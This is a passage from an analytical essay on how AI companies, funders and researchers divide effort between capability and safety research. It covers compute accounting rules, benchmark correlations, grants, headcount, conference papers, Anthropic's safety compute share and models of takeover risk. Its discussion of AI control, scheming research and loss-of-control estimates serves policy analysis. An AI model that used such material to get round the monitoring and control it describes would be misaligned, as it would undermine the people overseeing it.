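Research can also be sorted by its effect. Dean and Larsen count compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also helps safety. This includes experimenting on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and using models internally to support any of these. The rule is hard to get around, but it counts very little as safety research, because almost anything people learn about a model could help someone improve it. Effects may also take years to appear, but a company has to classify its compute now.

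Sorting by relative effect, meaning whether the work helps safety more than capability, avoids the first of these problems. It comes closest to what people want to know, because safety research has to catch up with capability research. But the result depends on how help is measured. In the earlier case, alignment research needs six more years and a dangerously capable system is four years away. A project that takes one year off both leaves alignment two years behind, as before, and gives governments a year less to prepare. A project that shortens both by a quarter leaves alignment needing four and a half years and the dangerous system three years away, which narrows the gap to eighteen months, though the dangerous system still comes first. Both projects could be said to help the two sides equally, the first when help is measured in years and the second when it is measured as a proportion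 of the time remaining.

Nobody can measure precisely how much safety research advances capability, so people rely on guesses. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* models a company that spends 25% of its compute on safety research. It assumes that this research advances capability as much as a further 5% spent directly on capability would, which is a spillover of one fifth. The true figure probably differs a lot between, say, mathematical theory and RLHF.

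### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

People had long argued, without much data, about how much research advances safety relative to capability. Some said that alignment differs from capability because it concerns what a system tries to do, not how much it can do. Others replied that people prefer smarter assistants, so training a model to satisfy people's preferences makes it smarter. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues considered both arguments unreliable and looked for a way to test the question. They worried that a developer could train a larger model, see its scores on safety benchmarks rise, and present ordinary progress in capability as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

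They began with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. From these they calculated a single capability score for each model, using the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most (statisticians call it the first principal component). It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on a safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation,

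1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 100%, unrelated ones about 0% and reversed ones −100%. If five models have the same ranking on both lists except that two neighbours swap places, the correlation is 90%.

Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences were about as closely correlated with capability as tests of general ability were with one another. The correlation with capability was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades the answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena had almost the same correlations with training compute as with capability, at 79.8% and 61.5%.

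Part of the correlation may exist because companies with the most compute also do the most alignment training, which would produce a correlation even if the benchmarks measured alignment well. This can't explain all of it, because the correlation for MT-Bench was still 64.2% among base models, and some of the best base models beat many chat models. The exact figures are less certain, because with only 26 models, the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 62% runs from roughly 30% to 80%.

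The result counts strongly against these two benchmarks but much less against alignment research. Both benchmarks measure whether an answer pleases a user or a grader, and a misaligned model could please them too. Ren and colleagues argue that if the worrying failures of alignment persist as models grow more capable, as many researchers expect, then a benchmark that improves with capability isn't measuring them. They found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be distinct from capability, and recommended that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability.

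A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since ranking models by the length of their names would probably give a very low one too. A high correlation can hide real progress, because it compares different models and shows little about what a particular technique does to one model. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues are more informative about this because they compared copies of one model, and the small amount of extra training presumably added little to its general ability. The August 2026 experiment with automated researchers screened out only methods that made a model less capable, so a method that raised safety and capability together would have passed.

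### A definition that expects relabelling

By late 2026, much of the argument had moved from benchmarks to compute. Benchmarks help to judge what research has achieved, but a rule on how companies divide their resources has to classify research that is still under way. Several groups wanted such a rule for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work and institutions can keep up.

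*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, November 2026) proposed a definition for laws or voluntary commitments that would restrict capability compute. Westover and Sheffield wanted a large cut in whatever the definition covers to slow AI progress substantially, even if companies change or rename their activities to avoid the cut. They also wanted the definition to be simple enough that reasonable experts would agree on how it classifies an activity, even when they disagree about how useful the activity is for capability.

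A company could relabel capability research as safety research by training a larger model than ever before and calling it a study of how deception changes with size. If a rule classified research by intention, the whole training run might count as safety research, even though it gave the company a more capable model. To prevent this, the rule would have to classify research by what the compute produced.

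The crudest solution is to count everything an AI company does as capability work. Westover and Sheffield accept that this would meet all their aims. They prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use the rest of their compute for safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. Their definition exempts "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", among other work. If it proves too hard to judge which work qualifies for these two exemptions, they would drop one or both.

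They don't claim to measure whether an activity improves capability, because they think the boundary is too fuzzy. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than leave capability research uncounted. This seems right for a rule meant to slow AI down, because a company allowed to use only 20% of its compute on capability could double its allowance by disguising another 20% as safety research.

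Over-counting can also hurt safety research. Suppose a safety experiment has a modest side benefit for capability and so counts against the 20%. It then has to compete for compute with work that improves the company's products much more, and it will probably lose. Safety researchers might respond by choosing projects with no capability benefit, even if others would do more for safety. The exemption for narrow safety work reduces this problem, but only for work that is clearly narrow.

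Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little compute as negligible, however they are labelled. This makes the rule much easier to apply, since nobody has to classify every conversation or small experiment. The rule also leaves out ideas that take little compute to develop, even though one that halves the cost of training could matter more than a month of experiments. But training a large model with that idea would still take a lot of compute, which would count under the rule.

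### How much the choice of rule changes

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures for its own safety compute, using a more lenient rule than Dean and Larsen's. Soni reported for Reuters that the company classifies compute as capability work if it advances safety and capability equally, and therefore calls its figures conservative. They are conservative compared with counting everything a safety team does, but work that helps safety somewhat more than capability can still count as safety, whereas Dean and Larsen would count it as capability. Anthropic also decides for itself which side each of its projects helps more.

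A hypothetical company illustrates how much the line between capability and safety research can matter. It uses 80 of every 100 hours of chip time for work that helps only capability. Its safety team uses the other 20 for work that helps only safety (4 hours), mostly safety (6), both equally (4), or mostly capability (6).

| Rule for what counts as safety | Safety share |
|---|---|
| Everything the safety team does | 20% |
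| Work that helps safety at least as much as capability | 14% |
| Work that helps safety more than capability (Anthropic) | 10% |
| Work that does not help capability at all (Dean and Larsen) | 4% |
| Nothing, because all company work counts as capability | 0% |

The company could report a share of 20% or 4% without changing any experiments. So comparing two companies means little unless both use the same rule. A trend within one company is more reliable, as long as the company keeps its rule and applies it consistently.

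### Whether a rough line is enough

AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate safety research from capability research, because companies know far more about their research than any regulator does and most of it is probably a mixture of the two. It would prefer to require companies to publish the code and results of whatever they count towards a safety minimum, with limited exceptions. A company that counted capability research towards the minimum would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Regulators would only need to check whether the company had published the research, which is easier than judging whether it is safety research. However, companies may keep their best production code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less relevant to the models they actually use. Alternatively, auditors could estimate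 how much a company's own models would gain from the capability insights in its safety research.

Dean and Larsen agree that a crisp definition is hard to give, but don't think one is necessary as long as a company can't use compute from the non-capability side to advance capability a lot. They propose that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute each one uses, and that an outside auditor verify the descriptions. The chance of picking at least one disguised capability project would be about 96% if such projects took up a tenth of the supposedly non-capability compute, and about 45% if they took up a fiftieth. Someone would still have to recognise from the company's own description that the project was capability work.

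So random checks are good at finding large abuses, and a rough line seems workable for a rule about large shares. It works less well for measuring a small share. Dean and Larsen think that extra auditing could limit the error in a company's accounts to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error hardly matters for capability research, which takes 64% in their example of a company without pacing. But non-capability research takes only 4% in the same example, so the error could be larger than the share itself.

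Other proposals require less classification of research. The think tank IFP would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and move resources away from them only if they cross a threshold. This requires identifying dangerous activities rather than everything that improves a model. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has proposed a measure that requires no classification of research, the perplexity of a model after pre-training. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of ten is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better.

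Perplexity would be harder to relabel than a research project, but it misses improvements from post-training and better tools, which account for much of what agents can do. It also measures how fast capability grows, not how much work goes into controlling it. Measuring that work still requires someone to classify each project by its purpose or by what it does, and to publish the rule along with the result.

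## How money, people, papers and compute divide

Companies publish very little about how they divide their research, so most estimates of the balance between capability and safety rely on things outsiders can count, such as grants, staff and conference papers. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate for its own compute. The estimated ratios of capability to safety range from about 11 to 1 to about 750 to 1, and much of the difference comes from what each count leaves out.

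### Grants and data centres

Philanthropic funding is the easiest AI safety funding to trace. The main donors gave about $550 million in 2025 and will probably give about $1.8 billion in 2026.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | 2026 (expected), $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
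| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | about 15 | about 20 |
| Total | about 550 | about 1,790 |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It accounts for 73% of the 2025 total and 56% of the 2026 total, so the field depends heavily on one couple's priorities.

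The 2026 column is partly guesswork. Longview, which advises large donors, moved about $177 million in the first half of the year, and its full-year figure is a projection at the same rate. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes, and $250 million is a guess at the part that will go to AI safety. Some money is counted twice because large funders give to smaller ones, but Coefficient's 2025 figure leaves out any grants it didn't make public.

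Not all of the money pays for research on control. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, funds work on the welfare of AI systems.

The usual comparison is with big technology companies' capital spending, most of which goes on data centres and their chips. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025. The plans Fortune listed in October 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion for this year. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) gave a forecast of nearly $700 billion for the largest data-centre operators, so expectations have climbed quickly. Capital spending comes to about $745 for every dollar of safety grants in 2025, and about $410 in 2026.

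These ratios compare two largely unrelated things, because most of the capital spending isn't for research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. The rest runs other companies' products. The leading developers also use part of their share to answer customers' questions. Some of the money goes to power contracts and leases on buildings that nobody will use for years.

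Even a generous allowance for all this leaves a large gap. If the leading developers used half of what the money buys, and put two thirds of that half into research and training (roughly Anthropic's proportion), about $247 billion of the 2026 spending would be for research. The ratio would then fall from 410 to about 140.

The safety side of the ratio is also wrong, because it includes only grants. It omits the safety teams that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fund themselves, government-funded institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and the salaries that universities pay professors who work on safety. Anthropic's compute for safety research alone probably costs more per year than all the grants of 2025, based on the rough calculation below.

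If the forecasts hold, grants will have more than tripled in a year when capital spending grew by 80%. In dollars, though, the increase in capital spending was about 180 times total grants for 2026.

### Counting the people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed headcount. It estimates that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety and another 500 on other safety work, such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These figures are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one.

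McAleese listed every organisation he could find, 70 of them on the technical side, and estimated each one's staff from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications. He calls each estimate an intuitive guess. His estimates include 50 people at the AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The four companies account for 90 of the 600 people, or 15%.

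Those company figures look too low. One reader wrote that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people, and another was surprised at how few McAleese gave for Anthropic. McAleese replied that he had counted teams working on safety full-time and could be missing many employees who work on it some of the time. Counting only full-time teams matters most at the companies, where people move between projects and where, as the previous section showed, the same project can serve both capability and control.

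Another reader argued that the true number might be 50–100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers, because McAleese's estimates for past years had gone up each time he revised them, presumably as he found researchers he had missed. But much of the increase comes from a change in method. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily. In 2025 he gave each organisation its current staff for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. This raises the past figures even if he had missed nobody. An undercount still seems likely, mainly because of the companies, but the revisions are weak evidence of its size.

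The same shortcut affects the growth estimate. McAleese found that the number of technical researchers was growing by 21% a year. If his early figures are too high, true growth was faster. A reader who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research, and growth from 30 to 600 in ten years is 35% a year.

This makes it hard to tell whether safety's share of researchers is rising. McAleese did not count capability researchers, but one commenter estimated that their number grows 30–40% a year. If it grows 35% a year, the ratio of safety to capability researchers would fall by more than a quarter in three years if safety grows at 21%, and stay the same if safety also grows at 35%. Neither growth estimate is good enough to show which is happening.

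Money for safety is growing much faster than the number of people working on it, by either estimate. Some of the new money will pay for compute and policy campaigns, and some will raise salaries, so tripling grants is unlikely to triple the number of researchers.

### Papers at three conferences

Conference papers give the clearest trend because the same method can cover every year. The three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and the middle of 2026. A language model classified every paper by its title and abstract, and labelled 2,328 of them (4.2%) as safety papers.

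| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | Papers on all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Safety's share of papers has grown about 25-fold, and in 2026 there were about 11 other papers for each safety paper. Adding the missing NeurIPS papers probably won't change these figures much, because the three conferences have had similar shares. The share rose from 1.5% to 4.2% in 2024, a year or so after ChatGPT's release, which is about how long researchers take to change direction and get a paper accepted.

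Interpretability is the largest subfield, with 657 papers, and alignment training has 457. Adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them) has 298, and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, has 286. Safeguards have 199 and scalable oversight has 164.

The subfields closest to the worry about superintelligence are small. Scheming and deception has 34 papers. Only nine are about "control" in the specialists' narrow sense of getting safe work out of a model that may be misaligned, and five are about models with deliberately planted faults. Together with the papers on scalable oversight and monitoring, these total 265, or about 0.5% of everything the conferences accepted. Some of the interpretability and training papers also help with control, so 0.5% is too low, but 4.2% is too high because it includes work such as robustness papers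 about misread road signs, which may be good but do little for anyone trying to correct a capable agent.

An older and widely quoted figure is 2%, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found by searching a large database of AI papers from around 2020. That figure and the latest one aren't comparable, so they don't show that safety's share has quadrupled. Georgetown defined safety more broadly, including topics such as fairness and general reliability, which the conference count puts in separate categories. It also compared safety with AI papers of every kind, including applied ones that these conferences would never publish. Because of these differences in definition, the conference count gives a safety share of 0.7% for 2019 to 2022, about a third of Georgetown's figure for roughly the same period.

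Papers also help to check the headcount. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, 150 had a verified link to a known safety organisation or funder. The other 84% came from researchers outside the groups that a list like McAleese's covers. Many of these researchers probably write one safety paper and several on other subjects, so they make up a smaller share of full-time equivalents than of papers. Even so, McAleese's count must miss much of their work.

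Paper counts have two opposing biases. Much safety research appears in blog posts, company reports or workshop papers rather than conference papers. Several of the most informative experiments in earlier sections came out this way. But companies have a stronger reason to keep capability research secret, because a better training method is worth money to a competitor. Paper counts could therefore overstate safety's share of all research, even though they leave out many of the best safety results.

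### One week of compute at Anthropic

Compute has an advantage over the other measures because capability and control research compete for it inside a company. It is also comparatively easy to check. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

Anthropic found that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work. This work includes alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

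The company also gave a figure of 12%, and journalists disagree about what it means. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) took it to be the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven work. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Business Today and Infobae took it to be safety's share within AI-driven work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports less precisely that 6–12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

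Soni's reading is almost certainly right. Most of the reports agree with it, and they appeared within about a day of Anthropic's announcement, whereas EconoTimes published five weeks later. Soni's reading also explains why Anthropic would give the two percentages together. If safety used 6% of the total compute and 12% of the AI-driven part, the AI-driven part can't have been more than about half of the total. If it was a fifth of the total, for instance, safety used 4.5% of the remaining compute.

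Safety may do better in the AI-driven part because its experiments usually need far less compute than training a leading model. For example, the nine agents that worked on weak-to-strong training in April together cost about $18,000. A single large training run can therefore reduce safety's share of compute even if no one cancels a safety project.

The 6% is a low estimate in some respects because it leaves out work that helps safety and capability equally. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), it also leaves out the compute for safety classifiers, the filters that screen what users ask for. These omissions are reasonable for a measure of control research. A more serious weakness is that the figure covers only one week. If a big training run started or finished that week, the share could be quite different the next. Anthropic expects the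 figures to change if companies agree to slow down, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

### What six percent is worth

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market flotation in October allows a rough conversion into dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use.

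Six percent of $5.93 billion is about $356 million for six months, or roughly $710 million a year. At that rate, one company's compute for safety costs about 30% more than all the philanthropic grants of 2025, not counting researchers' pay. The six-month sum would pay for nearly 20,000 experiments like April's.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a third or more. It applies a percentage from one week in July to the preceding six months. "Internal use" may include using Claude for contracts or marketing, which isn't research. The filing's main cost categories are the cost of serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing, so investors can't look up what the company spends on safety. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic runs its chips as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers.

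The sum is growing fast, whatever its exact size. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, and its growth at about fourfold a year. If the same proportions held, safety compute would have cost about $400 million in that quarter. Safety research at Anthropic can therefore grow quickly in dollars while its share stays at 6%, because the other 94% is growing at the same rate.

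Whether 6% is a lot depends partly on the company's stated goals. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* assesses its progress against five goals, the first of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". Six percent looks small for a first goal. Anthropic says compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research depends more on skilled people than on chips. That is fair, but the claim would be easier to assess if the company also published how many of its researchers work on safety.

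Some of what companies do for safety wouldn't appear in any such figures. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in. A delay can cost a company far more than an experiment does, but it uses no compute. Delays are rare, though, and Anthropic will not slow down for long by itself. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, finds that the company will pace its development only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps because it addresses investors.

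### What became of OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI made the best-known promise about compute. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, and Jan Leike, now at Anthropic. The team's goal was to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over that period.

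The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune then reported, citing interviews with people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had never come close to providing the 20% and had repeatedly turned down requests for chips.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the amount would have been much smaller than it sounded. The 20% referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and OpenAI meant to spread it over four years. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's spending on compute is now increasing about threefold a year. If its compute had grown at that rate since the promise, 20% of the 2023 stock would be about 0.7% of the stock three years later. Anthropic made no such promise, but its 6% of research compute is about 4%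 of all its compute, so it seems to devote a larger share to safety than OpenAI's promise would require today.

OpenAI's experience shows the risk of promises that outsiders can't check. The company never published how much compute the team received, so the public learned about the shortage only because people left and talked to journalists. A promise of 20% of current research compute, reported every quarter under a fixed rule, would be much harder to break.

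OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no well-known equivalent of Anthropic's estimate. OpenAI does publish how much of its research can be done by AI agents, and Soni reports that in September it began to publish regular accounts of unexpected behaviour by its models. These help outsiders judge the risk but don't show how much effort goes into reducing it. Anthropic has suggested that other companies release figures like its own, though they would first need a common method. Dean and Larsen propose one in which each company logs the chip-hours of every job it runs, and details such as who ran it and on what data, so that auditors can check the totals.

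### Which shares are rising

Safety's share of conference papers has clearly risen steeply. Grants are growing faster than capital spending, but that comparison covers only two years, and half of it is a forecast. The number of safety researchers has at least doubled since 2022, but there is no good evidence that their share has changed. The only data on compute, the measure that matters most inside companies, cover one week at one company, which is too little to show a trend.

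Money, headcount, papers and compute measure different things and cannot be converted into one another, so they cannot be combined into a single ratio. A doctoral student who publishes an interpretability paper on a grant from Coefficient Giving would add to the totals for money, headcount and papers, but very little to the total for compute. An engineer at Anthropic who spends a month checking a training run for faults might not be counted in any of them.

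AI agents make the headcount in particular less meaningful. If the roughly 30,000 agents inside Anthropic all used similar amounts of compute and 12% of their work was on safety, about 3,600 would be working on safety, six times the number of human technical researchers on McAleese's list. The agents don't yet replace that many people, but they run many of the experiments that junior researchers used to run. How many of them work on safety depends on how a company allocates its chips. Outsiders can count people, grants and papers fairly well, but they have the least information about compute, which increasingly determines how much research gets done.

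## What moving effort from capability to control would change

If Anthropic doubled safety's share of its research compute from 6% to 12%, its capability research would lose about a sixteenth of its compute. How much this would improve safety depends on tractability, meaning how much of a problem a given increase in effort solves.

### What another doubling buys

Tractability belongs to a framework from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The framework splits the good that an extra dollar does into three factors:

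good per dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness.

Importance is the good that comes from solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share solved, divided by the proportional increase in effort. If 10% more effort solves another 1% of a problem, its tractability is 0.1. Neglectedness is the proportional increase in effort that one dollar buys, so it falls as spending on a field grows. An extra $1 million would have added 0.18% to AI safety grants in 2025, but would add 0.056% to those expected in 2026. If importance and tractability haven't changed, a dollar given in 2026 does less than a third as much good as one given in 2025.

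A common rule of thumb is that progress grows with the logarithm of the total effort so far:

progress = a × log₂(effort) + b.

Each doubling of effort then produces the same amount of progress, a, whether it takes the field from 10 to 20 researcher-years or from 1,000 to 2,000. The rule makes sense if research questions vary enormously in difficulty. If about as many questions need four to eight researcher-years as need two to four, each doubling lets researchers answer about the same number of new questions. Nobody has measured whether questions about controlling AI follow this pattern, so the rule is only a starting assumption.

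Under this rule, moving compute to safety costs capability research least while safety's share is small:

| Change in safety's share of research compute | Safety gains | Capability loses |
|---|---|---|
| 6% to 12% | 1 doubling | 0.10 of a doubling |
| 12% to 24% | 1 doubling | 0.21 of a doubling |
| 24% to 48% | 1 doubling | 0.55 of a doubling |

The benefit takes time because the rule counts all the effort so far, and doubling the current rate doesn't immediately double that total. Anthropic's spending on compute has been doubling about every six months. If its safety compute has grown at the same rate, permanently doubling safety's share would make its cumulative total 50% higher after six months than it would otherwise have been, and 87.5% higher after eighteen. An 87.5% increase is about 0.9 of a doubling. At one doubling every six months, that would put safety research about five and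 a half months ahead of where it would have been, and capability research about half a month behind.

This looks like a good trade, but the benefit is modest. In the earlier example, alignment research finished two years after a dangerously capable system arrived, so a gain of six months would close only a quarter of that gap.

### When the rule fails

The rule fails most obviously if control depends on a single missing insight, because there is then no partial progress to measure. It may still describe the chance of finding that insight. Suppose the insight will take between 1 and 1,024 researcher-years to find, and each of the ten doublings in that range is equally likely to produce it. Each doubling of effort then adds ten percentage points to the chance of finding it. But if Yampolskiy is right that no such insight exists, more effort doesn't raise the chance at all.

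Some work also has to happen in sequence. If a research programme consists of four years of experiments that each depend on the last, and four years of work that people can divide up, it takes eight years in all. Doubling the staff cuts this to six years and doubling it again to five, but no number of people can get it below four. For work like this, slowing capability research helps more than adding money to safety research, because it provides time.

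People in the field complain about a shortage of trained people more than any other shortage. The Counterfactual, a blog about how to spend the wealth of AI companies' founders and foundations, counts only 30 to 60 grantmakers in AI safety. Three of them, the technical team at Coefficient Giving, gave out $140 million in a year, or about $47 million each. The blog concludes that the field couldn't absorb billions of dollars for research and would spend most of it on media campaigns and politics.

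Its own evidence is more encouraging. It quotes Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, who wrote that his team had tripled both its headcount and its grants in a year, while the good done per dollar stayed about the same. That is much better than the logarithmic rule predicts, although Hazell was judging his own team's grants. His account suggests that the immediate limit was the number of people assessing proposals, which a funder can fix by training more.

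Funders can also hire researchers away from capability work. According to The Counterfactual, most senior machine-learning researchers at the leading companies earn between $500,000 and $1 million a year. At those rates, $300 million a year would pay for 300 to 600 of them. By comparison, McAleese counted about 600 people in all of technical AI safety. Each hire would also take someone out of capability research. But many would refuse, and those who came would need time to learn which questions matter.

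Extra compute would be easier to use. Doubling Anthropic's safety compute would cost roughly another $710 million a year, which would pay for about 32 million hours of the kind of agent research that Wen and colleagues ran at $22 an hour. Running the experiments would be simple, but finding enough good questions and enough people to check the answers would be harder, because agents are still poor at designing evaluations.

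### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considers the risk of an AI takeover "very elastic" to how hard people try, Transformer reports. The essay *the current bottleneck is political will not research* gives his estimates for the two ends of his scale. Under Plan D, which is roughly today's world, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place, and he estimates the risk at about 45%. Under Plan A, governments enforce a strong international agreement that slows development, and the estimate falls to about 7%.

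If he is right, trying hard would remove about five sixths of the risk. But these are one expert's tentative judgements, since nobody has data on worlds with and without such an agreement. Plan A also differs from Plan D in several ways at once, because it gives researchers more time and money and makes companies adopt precautions that they now skip. The essay argues that most of these precautions are basic and that people have known about them from the start, but that competition keeps companies from using them. So the gap between 45% and 7% doesn't show what extra research would achieve by itself.

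The estimates also assume that each plan is already in place. If Plans A and D were the only possibilities, and campaigning raised the chance of Plan A from 10% to 20%, the overall risk would fall from about 41% to 37%. That would be a huge benefit for the cost of a campaign, but much smaller than the difference between Plan D's 45% risk and Plan A's 7%.

How much extra control research can achieve also depends on how high the risk is without it. David Dalrymple estimates a 5–8% chance of extinction if there is no further progress on alignment, so on his view more research could lower the risk by at most that much. Yampolskiy thinks the risk is very high and that research can't lower it. Extra research would achieve the most if people like Greenblatt are right that the risk is both high and avoidable.

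### A model of one company's compute

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives a more detailed answer using a mathematical model that others can inspect and change. It follows one AI company from when AI automates all its coding until AI outperforms the top human experts in every field. At "full speed", the company puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. In the model, it reaches that level in 18 months, with a 75% chance of permanently losing control on the way.

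The company's total compute doubles every six months whatever it does. Capability research speeds up with the square root of its compute, and also as the models doing the research improve. The square root and the growth in compute both limit the delay from taking compute away. If the company halved capability's share to 25%, it would finish only 4.1 months later.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. If s is safety's share of compute, the amount of knowledge added each month is proportional to

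½ + ½√(s / 5%).

People can learn by studying models already in use, so learning can reach half its full speed without dedicated compute. Doubling the share of compute dedicated to it from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Over 18 months, this adds as much knowledge as 3.7 more months at the old rate, compared with 5.5 months under the logarithmic rule.

The danger at any moment is

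(h + k × pace) × e^(−S).

Here h is the monthly risk from having a system of a given capability, and k is the risk from making the next advance. If the company slows down, it faces the same total risk from advances but spends more months exposed to h. The last term is the protection from safety knowledge, which reduces both risks by the same proportion. Adding up the reduced risks over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

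A regulator then divides the compute to minimize that probability. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No advance can arrive more than a year late.

If the shares stay constant over time and all the added safety compute comes from customers, safety's share can rise from 5% to 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. The chance falls further, to 51%, if safety gets more than a third of all compute at first and drops back to 5% halfway through the climb in capability. An early increase works better because the knowledge gained gives protection from then on, and because customers lose less early on, when the company has less compute and weaker models to serve them with.

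If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach cuts it to 14%. The two reductions are one result applied to different starting points, since H falls by just under half each time.

### Who gives up the compute

In Gan's main result, the extra compute for safety comes from compute that would have served customers. Capability research keeps its 50% share of compute, and every advance arrives on its original date. Letting the regulator take compute from capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point.

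This changes when the regulator can ask customers for a larger sacrifice, because each further chip they give up is a greater loss than the one before. The table gives the lowest chance of catastrophe that Gan found for three limits on customers' losses. The last two columns differ in whether customers can use the chips that capability research no longer needs at the end. If they can, they lose more when the end is delayed.

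| Limit on services lost | Only customers give up compute | Capability research may too, and customers can use the freed chips | Capability research may too, but customers can't use the freed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% | 28% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% | 15% |

The best source of compute for safety work also depends on how much the company already uses for capability research. If that share is above about 64% of all compute, capability research is the better source, however much compute customers could use. Gan notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went on something other than serving paying customers, and concludes that extra safety compute there should come from capability research.

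The conclusion is less secure than the 73% figure suggests. That figure also includes free users, safety research and the company's other internal uses. Removing free users and safety research, using the estimates in the previous section, leaves about 62%, just below the point at which the answer changes. Gan accepts that the true share could be below that point. On the other hand, demand for Anthropic's models has historically exceeded its capacity, so its customers are already going without compute they would pay for.

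### What the result depends on

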